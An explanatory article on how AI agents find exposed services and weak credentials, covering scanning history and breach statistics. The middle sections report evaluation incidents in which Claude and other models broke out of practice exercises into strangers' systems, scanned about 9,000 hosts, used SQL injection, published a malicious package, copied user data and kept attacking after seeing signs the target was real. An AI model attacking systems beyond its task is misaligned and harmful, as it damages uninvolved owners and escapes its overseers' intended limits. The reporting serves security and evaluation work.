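# AI Agents as Autonomous Attackers: How They Find Exposed Systems and How Threat Models Change

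## What are autonomous AI attackers, exposed services and misconfigurations?

An autonomous AI attacker is an AI agent that carries out most of a computer break-in itself. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer. The model reads what the tools return and chooses what to do next, and it can continue for a long time without a person approving each step. Criminals and states have used such agents against real organisations. Agents have also attacked real systems without being told to, while working on an unrelated task.

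Much of what these agents find is ordinary. The internet has always had carelessly configured computers, and programs that search for them are older than the web.

### One small firm and its weak points

A twelve-person firm that sells bicycle parts might have a website where customers place orders, a database of their names and addresses, and a video recorder in the warehouse that stores security camera footage. Each of these runs on a host, meaning any computer or device that others can reach over a network, so the recorder counts as a host just as the web server does. Every host connected directly to the internet has a numerical address. IPv4, the older and still very common address system, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses.

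A service is a program on a host that waits for connections and answers them. One host can run several, each at its own numbered port, like flats at one street address. A service that accepts connections from the whole internet is an exposed service. The firm exposes its website on purpose so that customers can reach it. A copy of its database is also exposed, but by accident. Last spring a contractor put the copy on a rented server to test something, let that server accept connections from anywhere, set no password and forgot about it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that some owners choose to put their devices on the public internet, while others do so unknowingly and run a higher risk of attack.

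The contractor left behind a misconfiguration, a security gap that comes from how someone set a system up. The database software works as its makers intended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines misconfiguration in its glossary as an "incorrect or suboptimal configuration" that may lead to vulnerabilities. NIST generally counts configuration mistakes as vulnerabilities, but one of its testing programmes uses that word only for flaws in software. The narrower sense is more useful for following attacks, because it separates a setting that the owner can change from a fault that only the software's maker can repair. Misconfiguration has also risen in the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used ranking of security risks in web applications. It was fifth in the 2021 edition and second in 2025, according to the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit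 MITRE.

The warehouse recorder still has its factory password, which also opens thousands of identical recorders. A credential is anything that proves a right to enter, such as a password or a digital key. A weak credential is one that is default, guessable or reused. Even a strong credential, such as a long random key, becomes a leaked credential if the firm's web developer pastes it into a public code repository, where anyone who finds it can use it.

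Finally, the website runs on shop software that the firm has not updated for a year. In that time the maker has announced a flaw in the old version and issued a fix. Such a flaw is called a known vulnerability, and announcing it helps attackers as well as customers. NIST notes that various organisations keep public databases of vulnerabilities, arranged by software version, so anyone who learns which version a site runs can look up its known flaws. The software may also contain a zero-day, which is a flaw unknown to anyone able to fix it. The firm can do little about a zero-day directly, but it might take a morning to close the database, change the recorder's password and install the update.

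### The stages of an intrusion

In a typical intrusion, the attacker finds a target, gets in, gains more access, moves to other machines and takes data. MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that many security teams use as a shared vocabulary. It sorts the methods under 15 goals, five of which match these stages: reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. Several others are things an intruder does along the way, such as hiding, keeping a foothold or stealing account names and passwords. Another, called impact, covers attackers who end by manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems instead of taking data.

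For the bicycle firm, the long version might start with the camera recorder. An intruder scans the internet, contacting many hosts to learn which services they run, and finds the recorder. The factory password still works, but it gives the intruder control of little more than camera footage. However, whoever installed the recorder wanted email alerts and saved an office account's login on it. The intruder uses that login to reach the office computers, one of which holds the supplier contracts.

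The open database requires none of this, because anyone who finds it can read it. The attacker goes straight from the first stage to the last. In real intrusions, attackers often skip, repeat and reorder the stages, so the list is best read as a set of problems that an attacker may have to solve.

### Searching the internet before AI

Programs have been solving the first two of those problems without human help since at least 1988. On 2 November that year, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread across the internet. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) classed it as a worm, meaning a program that runs by itself and can pass a full working copy of itself to other machines. The Morris worm got in through flaws in two common server programs, and through some machines' practice of accepting logins from others without asking for a password.

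It also guessed passwords. UNIX systems then kept users' passwords, in scrambled form, in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm scrambled words from lists, including the standard online dictionary, and looked for matches. Fifteen years later, Spafford recalled in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that some sites had reported that this quickly broke more than half of their passwords. The internet had roughly 60,000 hosts at the time of the attack, and by some estimates the worm affected between 3,000 and 6,000 of them.

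The Morris worm read files on each machine it entered to learn which other machines it could reach from there, then spread to those. It did not search the whole internet, a method that came later.

Shodan, a search engine for devices, went online in 2009. It contacts devices directly connected to the internet and stores what their software sends back, chiefly the banner, a short description that many services give to anyone who connects and that often includes the program's name and version. Its creator, John Matherly, had wanted to record which products people were using, according to *Mapping the Internet of Things* in Communications of the ACM. Users soon found other things in the index, including a water treatment plant outside Houston and the cyclotron of a US national laboratory. Operators of industrial equipment had often relied on nobody knowing it was there. With an index of this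 kind, a person can look up a certain sort of device without scanning for it themselves.

Doing the scanning oneself became much easier in 2013. Until then, a complete survey of the public IPv4 addresses with standard tools took weeks or many machines. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, presented a free program that could check one port on every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes, using a single mid-range computer with a fast connection. ZMap is faster mostly because it does less for each address. The usual tool, Nmap, keeps a record of each connection, waits for answers and retries when none arrives. By default, ZMap sends a single packet to each address, keeps no record of it and moves on. The researchers estimated that this finds about 98 per cent of the hosts listening at that moment, and they measured a speed more than 1,300 times that of Nmap's most aggressive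 default settings.

A scanner this fast could overwhelm a network if it went through the addresses in numerical order, so ZMap visits them in a random-looking order. It calculates this order as it goes, so it doesn't have to record which addresses it has visited. It starts from a random number and repeatedly multiplies by a second number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime above 2<sup>32</sup>. With a suitable multiplier (a primitive root), the sequence passes through every whole number below that prime exactly once before returning to its start. IPv4 addresses are numbers below 2<sup>32</sup>, so the sequence covers them all. The program needs to store only three numbers: the multiplier, the first address and the current one.

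The ZMap team built its scanner for research but recognised from the start that attackers could use it too. In one trial, the team located 3.4 million devices with known vulnerabilities in a service that home equipment uses to find other equipment. It warned that scanning at this speed could let attackers exploit a new flaw widely within hours of its discovery. A decade later, *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reported that ZMap sent about 35 per cent of the packets in the most common kind of internet-wide scan in the first quarter of 2024. Most ZMap traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers, many of which sell firms information about their own exposed systems, but some comes from attackers. A newly connected device will therefore receive scans even if nobody intends to attack it, and its owner usually cannot tell from the first packet whether the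 sender is an attacker.

In 2016, malware named Mirai combined scanning and password guessing to take over cameras, routers, video recorders and similar devices, then used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructed how it spread. An infected device sent packets to random addresses to find hosts that offered an old remote-login service. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a built-in list of 62, many of them factory settings. If a pair worked, the device reported the address and login to a central server. A separate program then installed Mirai on the new device, which started scanning too.

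Mirai did little more than this, and it infected almost 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours. The number later settled between 200,000 and 300,000 for a time and peaked at about 600,000. Many were devices like the bicycle firm's recorder. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could capture enough cheap devices to threaten even some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

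### What an agent adds to a script

Mirai is an example of a fixed script, meaning a program whose author wrote every step in advance. A fixed script can still have branches. Mirai checked what kind of system it had entered and fetched the matching version of itself, and the Morris worm had several routes into a machine, but a programmer had foreseen each branch. If Mirai reached the bicycle firm, it would take over the recorder and miss the open database, the more serious of the two mistakes, because its instructions didn't cover databases.

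A person has to rewrite a script to change what it does. After Mirai's source code became public in September 2016, people rewrote it repeatedly. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 different credential lists, containing 371 distinct passwords in total, in samples of Mirai and its variants. People also modified later versions to target other kinds of services. Durumeric and colleagues report that between 2021 and 2023, variants of Mirai began using ZMap as their scanner.

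An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in information from its surroundings, tracks what has happened over many turns, makes and carries out plans towards a goal, and changes things in the outside world by using tools or communicating with other agents. In practice, an agent works in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, and the model writes a request to use one. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The loop continues until the model stops or something interrupts it.

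The agent's ability to interpret replies is what matters most to an attacker. Suppose an agent connects to the firm's forgotten server and gets back an unfamiliar greeting. A script that expects a particular reply would record a failure and go on to the next address. A capable agent can recognise that the greeting comes from a database, notice that the database asks for no password, see from the labels that it holds customer records, and judge whether they are useful for its goal. If the agent finds a login for the office network there, it can try it, although nobody planned that step.

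This flexibility has some value even in the dull early stages, because messy replies are common. A scan such as ZMap's shows only that something at an address answered. Identifying it takes a further check, and services often don't run on their usual ports. Durumeric and colleagues cite a finding that only 3 per cent of services using HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, run on the port officially assigned to it.

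The agent is more flexible than a scanner, but slower and more expensive. ZMap can send 1.4 million packets a second, while an agent has to run a large model for every decision, and the model sometimes misreads a result or continues with a bad approach. An attacker can combine the two by giving the agent a scanner or a search index as a tool and having it focus on the replies that look promising.

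### Threat models

Whether the bicycle firm should worry about any of this depends on its threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what limits them. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, written for people who draft internet standards, use the term slightly more narrowly, for the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has, including information, computing power and control over the system. In their account, a threat model identifies the threats that matter and explicitly rules others out of scope. Some threats have to be excluded because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, and a defender who excludes nothing cannot decide where to spend money.

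Their example shows how much a threat model can leave out. The usual model for designing internet protocols assumes that an attacker controls almost all of the connection between two computers and can read, alter or forge any message. It also assumes that nobody has broken into either computer. That assumption is sensible when designing a protocol, but it would exclude every weakness described above for the bicycle firm.

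A firm like this one seldom writes its threat model down. It has one all the same, in the form of what its owner believes, and that might go as follows. Scripts like Mirai will try the obvious passwords on anything connected to the internet, at no cost to whoever runs them. A skilled human intruder could do a great deal more, but skilled intruders are few, their time is valuable, and they have better things to do than read the files of a shop with twelve employees. The NIST's *threat modeling*|

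 glossary entry covers the defending side as well as the attacking one, and on that side the owner's belief comes down to an assumption that being small and dull is a protection.

### Advice, directed attacks and unrequested attacks

A threat model begins with who is attacking and what they want, and the answers depend on how the attack uses AI. In the mildest case, a person asks a chatbot for help, such as explaining an error message or drafting a deceptive email, and then carries out the intrusion personally. The AI may make that person faster or more competent, but a human is still involved at every step, gets tired, and has to decide whether the target is worth more time. Chu's survey draws roughly this line between assisted and autonomous attacks. It includes the autonomous exploitation of vulnerabilities and leaves uses such as automated phishing and writing malicious software to a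 separate literature.

In a directed attack, a person tells an agent to attack real systems, supplying the goal and perhaps a list of targets. If the agent then decides most of the steps itself, it is an autonomous attacker, as in the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025. No sharp boundary separates this from using AI for advice, because the difference depends on how many of the decisions the human makes. Cases range from a person who approves every command the agent proposes, which is close to asking a chatbot for advice, to one who types a single sentence and comes back the next morning. Outsiders often have to infer how much the human decided from incomplete evidence.

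An unrequested attack happens when an agent with a legitimate job meets an obstacle or misjudges where its task ends, and attacks a real system that nobody told it to attack. Its goal may be as harmless as finishing a piece of research. The system's owner suffers the same intrusion as in a requested attack, but the usual questions about an attacker's motive are not useful.

Permission to attack one system does not extend to others. Companies routinely have agents break into practice systems to measure the agents' abilities. If an agent strays from the practice system and attacks a stranger's server, that attack is unrequested, even though the agent was told to break into something. This is a practical risk, as Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

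## How does an AI agent search for a system it can get into?

Criminals do not publish records of their searches, so the most detailed public accounts come from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then looked for similar cases among its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

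All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text called the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the practice networks. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. A misconfiguration that neither company had noticed gave the machines internet access.

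The searches followed a common pattern. The agent starts with a goal and tries the obvious place to pursue it. If that fails, it searches more widely, checking many systems and investigating those that respond. It then uses the first weakness that seems to bring it closer to the goal, usually a simple one because those are quick to check. What it finds inside the system can start another search. Nobody has to plan this in advance, and the agent can keep trying new actions until it reaches its goal.

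### Four searches

In September 2026 Anthropic published a fuller reconstruction of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a certain user of a fictional company's chat application. In the Opus 4.7 run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent roughly the first 1,800 of its 2,074 actions attacking the practice system without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, and within about ten actions it found the live website of a real company with almost the same name.

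Because the flag was a user's name, the model went through the real company's users after getting in. It downloaded all their email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped when the company's server stopped responding. Three other runs of the same exercise ended at the same company, which suggests that the mistake was a likely result of an unsolved task, an open connection and a shared name.

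An unreleased research model searched more widely. It was working on its practice target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and eventually scanned the surrounding addresses in case one of them held the flag. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Anthropic. It tried to enter several of the machines that answered and got into one, a company's internet-facing application. It used basic weaknesses, including a debugging page that displayed login details and SQL injection, a long-known flaw in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command.

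In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to reach the company's database.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its practice target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept searching and found a stranger's machine that it could enter. There it found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator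 access, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached its text limit.

In that case the search continued partly because the agent had no working way to stop. Anthropic found something similar when it replayed the research model's run with one change to the instructions, an option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model took this option within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was gone. In replays that started later, while it was deliberating over whether its environment was real, it took the option within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The replays cover only one model and one run, but they suggest that a long search is not inevitable once the intended route closes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to confirm that every exercise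 has a solution before running it, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

### Targets chosen by accident

The first of these organisations became a target because of its name, and none of them became a target because of its money or secrets. Opus 4.7 treated the first company as part of the exercise because of that name and because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run, interrupted it at various points and asked the model what the website was. On average, it gave a 47 per cent probability that the site belonged to a real company taking part by arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 per cent that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

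The research model could not find its target, but it saw live machines at nearby addresses and concluded that they were targets for other players. Its victim was the one that let it in. Cloud providers rent out machines from shared blocks of addresses, so neighbours on the network may be unrelated. The Opus 4.6 version saw that a group of machines had all started at once and inferred that someone had set them up for the exercise. The security company that installed the malicious package was unknown to Mythos 5.

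The same sort of accident could happen to the bicycle firm's forgotten database. It sits on a rented server among strangers' machines, one of which might be the target that an agent has just lost. The agent would not need to know what the firm sells. It would find a nearby server that responds and requires no password, and it might look inside for whatever its task requires.

Attacks without a personal motive are much older than AI agents. Mirai, the malware that took over cameras and routers in 2016, picked addresses at random. An agent chooses its target for a reason, even if a mistaken one, that comes from a task the victim cannot see. The owner of an exposed device can expect random scans and measure how often they arrive, but cannot know that someone designing a test has invented a company with a name similar to the owner's.

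### When signs appeared that the target was real

Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real system in all four of its runs, but this did not make it stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Early in the run, before it published the package, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing it on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. When real machines began to install the package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

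The research model spent longer on the question. After losing its target, it ran several checks on its connection and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Much later it came across the name of a real company, decided that the system was outside the exercise and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. Later tests weakened that reading. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised that the system was outside the exercise, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. The model might have stopped later in the other replays, but it was probably luck that it stopped when it did in the original run.

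Each of these misreadings kept a candidate system in the search. Finding a live neighbouring system should have led the research model to check who owned it, but the model treated it as another place where the flag might be. Anthropic's September reassessment attributes such errors partly to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic initially reached had detected the intrusion, so they could not correct the mistake. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the first three incidents the next day and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, although the earliest of these intrusions dated from April. Two organisations are too few to show how often such intrusions go unnoticed, but in both cases the search ended for reasons other than detection by the victim.

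### How far these records can be generalised

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often an agent will attack a stranger's system. The total mixes many different exercises, and many of them may have given the model no reason to look beyond the practice network. Anthropic also defined its incidents by unauthorised access, so an agent that searched thousands of addresses and found no way in would not have counted. The published cases therefore show what successful searches look like, but little about unsuccessful ones. In September, the company described a much broader check of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). It found no further cases of similar or greater severity, but that does not rule out milder ones.

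The test conditions were also unusual. The models ran without Anthropic's usual misuse filters and monitoring, though they had gone through their usual safety training. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. The models' task was to break into systems, and they had been told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat any system they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic observed in August that exercises of this kind favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

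Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* relies on Anthropic's account, apart from a statement from Irregular, which said that its own investigation was continuing. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation.

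A second set of tests removes one of these limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they did not have to find an explanation for a connection that was supposed to be missing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI recorded, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI described an agent that kept looking for unintended ways to complete a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

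Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, far more than one in 23,500. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI, too, had switched off the developers' filters. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the difficulty of the task and the freedom to use the internet strongly affect whether an agent's search reaches strangers' systems.

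### How the search differs from a scan

The research model searched nine thousand targets, a tiny number for a conventional scanner. *XMap* (2026) presents a reworked and extended version of ZMap that, like the original, can scan the entire IPv4 address space in under 45 minutes. Nine thousand targets are about one in 480,000 of those addresses, and such a scanner could send a packet to each of them in less than a hundredth of a second. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

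Such a scanner treats every address the same way and gets little information from each reply. Durumeric and colleagues note that network equipment along the way sometimes replies when the service is absent, so a reply doesn't prove the service is there. After the follow-up checks, someone still has to decide which results are worth pursuing.

Researchers had automated parts of that decision before language models arrived. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes tools such as Cauldron, which combined vulnerability scanner output with a map of the network and a database of known attacks to work out likely routes for an intruder. These tools relied heavily on databases compiled in advance and still needed human supervision.

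The first systems to use language models, such as PentestGPT, could reason about what to try next, but a person had to run the commands and report the results back, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Giving the model tools let it run the commands and read the results itself.

Most systems that attempt a whole penetration test begin with reconnaissance, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). Some of these agents do little scanning themselves. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that queries an online index of internet-connected devices, similar to Shodan, and adjusts its search based on the results. Others look up earlier vulnerability data to decide which hosts to examine first. Another system identifies unfamiliar services by pairing an agent that searches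 the web for information with one that checks whether the proposed label is consistent. Its accuracy is 95.86 per cent across many protocols.

Selection of this kind may become more important as more devices use IPv6, the newer address system. IPv6 has so many addresses that trying them all is impractical, as *XMap* notes, so a searcher needs clues about where to look. An agent can use a company name, a neighbouring address or a document found on another machine, even if no programmer anticipated that clue.

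The same freedom means that an agent, unlike a scanner, must decide when to abandon one line of attack for another. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists this among the tasks that current models find difficult, along with interpreting output from many different tools and keeping to a coherent strategy over many steps. Opus 4.7, for example, persisted too long against its practice target, taking 1,800 actions without success. Most of the systems in these surveys have searched only practice networks, and He and colleagues warn that capture-the-flag-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do elsewhere.

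*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the design of the search matters. It describes an authorised test of several agent systems on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts, close in size to the research model's 9,000 targets. The systems used models from 2025, which are well behind the current ones. One system, Incalmo, followed a rigid task plan, stalled in early reconnaissance and found nothing. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, had a supervising model that assigned work to as many as eight other agents at once. It found weaknesses that took more skill to discover and exploit, though it also reported more false alarms than the human testers.

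Two simpler systems, Codex and CyAgent, fell in between. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the human testers kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. Most of what the two systems reported was what a scanner would find. They had located a service on the network and sometimes taken one more step, such as confirming that it let in anyone who connected.

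## Why are exposed services and weak passwords usually found first?

Like Codex and CyAgent, other agents have found mostly simple gaps. Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* reviews Anthropic's cases and three other break-ins by agents. All of them involved familiar weaknesses, although the one at Hugging Face also involved a zero-day.

Attackers probably find exposed services and weak passwords first mainly because checking for them takes so little effort. They can check thousands of systems for a missing or obvious password, even if this seldom works. Looking for a new flaw in a program takes much longer and may still produce nothing.

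### The cheapest order of search

Suppose a searcher has a list of checks, such as trying a factory password on a camera or spending a week looking for a new flaw in some shop software. Each check has a probability of success and requires some amount of money, time or computing. The searcher runs the checks one at a time and stops at the first success. To minimize the expected resources used, the searcher should divide each check's probability of success by the resources it requires and start with the highest ratio.

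An example with two checks shows why. Check A succeeds with probability *p* and takes effort *c*, while check B succeeds with probability *q* and takes effort *d*. The checks are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the other's chance of success.

If the searcher tries A first, it always spends effort *c*, and spends a further *d* only if A fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected effort is *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If it tries B first, the expected effort is *d* + (1 − *q*)*c*. The second amount minus the first is *pd* − *qc*, so A should go first whenever *pd* > *qc*. Dividing both sides by *cd* gives *p*/*c* > *q*/*d*.

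The argument extends to a list of any length. Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't change the effort that goes into earlier checks. It doesn't change the expected effort on later ones either, because the searcher reaches them only if both checks in the pair fail, and the chance of that is the same in either order. The swap changes only the expected effort on the pair itself, which is lower when the check with the higher ratio comes first. Any list that isn't in descending order of this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping such pairs until none is left lowers the expected effort each time and puts the whole list in descending order.

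Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, derived the same rule as a special case of a broader problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes that contain unknown rewards. If every successful box holds the same prize, *R*, each box has a score of *R* − *c*/*p*, and the searcher should next open the box with the highest score. Because *R* is the same for every box, that is the box with the highest *p*/*c*. Barnett, writing about problem-solving methods, pointed out that a method's ratio does not depend on which other methods exist. So if someone publishes a quick test for a new flaw, an attacker can add it to the existing order without re-ranking the other tests.

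In a made-up example, one check takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds once in 100 tries, so each success takes 100 units on average. Another takes 100 units and succeeds once in 5 tries, so each success takes 500. The second check is 20 times as likely to work on any one try, but it takes five times as much effort per success.

If an attacker has only one easy check and one hard check, the order hardly matters: the expected effort is 100 units with the easy check first and 100.8 with the hard one first. But an attacker can usually repeat an easy check on other hosts. With 100 easy checks and one hard check, the expected effort is 100 units if the easy checks go first and about 151 if they go last. The chance of finding something by the end of the list is about 71 per cent either way.

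### Why agents need not do the sum

This arithmetic explains the pattern but does not show that language models calculate any ratios. Opus 4.7 persisted with its practice system for a long time, which does not suggest careful calculation.

Simple methods can account for most successful break-ins even if an agent runs its checks in random order. If it spends 1,000 units of effort on each kind of check in the example, it can expect ten successes from the low-effort check and two from the high-effort one. Someone who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that the agent prioritized simple methods.

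Models have probably also learned from people to try exposed services and weak passwords first. Much public writing about security covers default passwords and open databases, and an agent can look up more while it works. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which agents took techniques from public vulnerability databases and code repositories during the attack. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* provides similar evidence from people who asked AI for help with malicious software. Most of that help concerned well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing malware examples using the same technique. Less than 2.5 per cent of cases involved techniques with one known example or none. Those people chose what to ask for, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what an agent would do by itself.

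A simple check also gives a clear result. If a database returns its contents to an unauthorized user, the response immediately confirms that the agent has gained access. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is harder to interpret, because the owner may have installed the fix, the program may be a different version, or the agent may have made a mistake. Finding out which of these happened takes more work.

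The same simple check, whether a service allows access without a password, also works on many products, including databases, cameras and control panels. But an exploit usually works only on particular versions of one program, so an agent has to identify the program first.

### How common the gaps are

The low-effort check in the example succeeded once in 100 tries. A survey by the security company Intruder found that real success rates vary widely between products. Marr explains in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the company collected just over two million hosts, largely by looking for web addresses whose names suggested AI software. It found about a million exposed services on them and checked whether several popular products required a login.

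| Product | What it does | Exposed servers | Open without a login | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs language models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | Over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Builds AI workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The share for Ollama is more than 100 times the share for Open WebUI, and default settings probably account for much of the difference. Ollama has no built-in login system, and its maintainers have made clear that they do not plan to add one, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 12,269 Ollama servers open to anyone. Marr also found other AI projects that have logins turned off by default. An owner who puts such a program on the internet and changes nothing else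 leaves it open.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, based on research with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, a much larger figure than LeakIX's. The two numbers are not directly comparable because SentinelOne counted every host it could reach over many observations, while LeakIX counted only servers without a login.

Even 175,108 Ollama servers would occupy only about one in 24,500 IPv4 addresses, so an agent that tried addresses at random would seldom find one. If it started from a list of these servers, Intruder's survey suggests that roughly three in ten might give it access. A quick scan or an index therefore makes the slower check that follows much more likely to succeed. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets had no such list and was only guessing that its lost target might be nearby.

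Known vulnerabilities are sometimes more common than missing logins. Intruder also sampled installations of one AI tool, which Marr does not name, and over 90 per cent had serious known vulnerabilities. When the company checked again a week later, someone had found another flaw overnight, and none of the installations had the fix. Marr considers AI software worse on average than anything else Intruder has investigated, so these rates would be a poor guide to software in general. Intruder also has a commercial interest in reporting such gaps, because it sells a service that finds them.

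Weak passwords are harder to count from outside, because a surveyor would have to log in to other people's systems to confirm them. Verizon measured how long they last in the cloud accounts of outside companies that an organisation relies on. Those companies took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. They resolved half of the problems with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, within a month. Slow repair keeps the success rate of a simple check high, because an attacker who misses a weakness in January may still find it in July.

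The evidence on leaked credentials is mostly examples rather than rates. Marr describes chatbots that displayed their owners' secret keys to any visitor. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers intrusions the Google-owned company investigated in 2025, describes several cases in which attackers got into code repositories and searched them for passwords and keys. Neither source estimates how many usable keys are publicly exposed.

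### How breaches begin

Breach data fit less well with the idea that exposed services and weak passwords are found first because finding them takes little effort. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of cases and by abusing credentials in 13 per cent. Exploitation had accounted for 20 per cent the year before and had never previously been the most common way in, according to Security Point Break (2026). It also reports that the figure for credential abuse fell partly because Verizon changed its method and separated out pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to deceive someone.

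Mandiant's figures are similar. Of the investigations in which the company could identify how the intruder got in, 32 per cent began with an exploit and 9 per cent with stolen credentials, down from 16 per cent in 2024.

On these figures, flaws in code matter much more than passwords. Part of the conflict disappears because exploiting a known vulnerability can also take little effort. Once someone has written a working exploit, others can try it on every exposed copy of the program, and many copies will not have the fix. Verizon reports that organisations fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, and that the median time to do so was 43 days.

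Verizon's comparison also leaves out breaches that it classes as errors. If someone copied the bicycle firm's forgotten database, that breach might well be left out, because the attacker would have needed neither an exploit nor a password.

How attackers get in also depends on the kind of attack. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, password guessing (20 per cent) and stolen credentials (10 per cent) together accounted for slightly more intrusions than exploits did (27 per cent). The largest group of ransomware cases, 30 per cent, began with access that another attacker had already obtained, so the first weakness was the one used in that earlier intrusion. In cloud systems, exploits accounted for only 6 per cent of intrusions, and attackers most often got in by deceiving someone over the telephone.

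The flaws that Mandiant most often saw attackers exploit were zero-days in large business programs from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. This is harder to explain by saying that attackers start with the easiest checks. All three flaws were in internet-facing web application servers, so exposure still mattered, but nobody could have found them by trying obvious passwords.

These records mostly describe human attackers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings, wrote that the company did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The records are good evidence of which gaps exist and which ones work for attackers, but weaker evidence of what an agent would choose.

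There are too few known agent cases to give percentages. Tenable lists seven incidents from November 2025 to August 2026, and weak logins and missing updates together describe them better than weak logins alone. Tenable calls weak or exposed login systems the common entry point, but in JADEPUFFER, one of the seven, an agent carried out an extortion attack that began with a known vulnerability in Langflow, a product in Intruder's survey.

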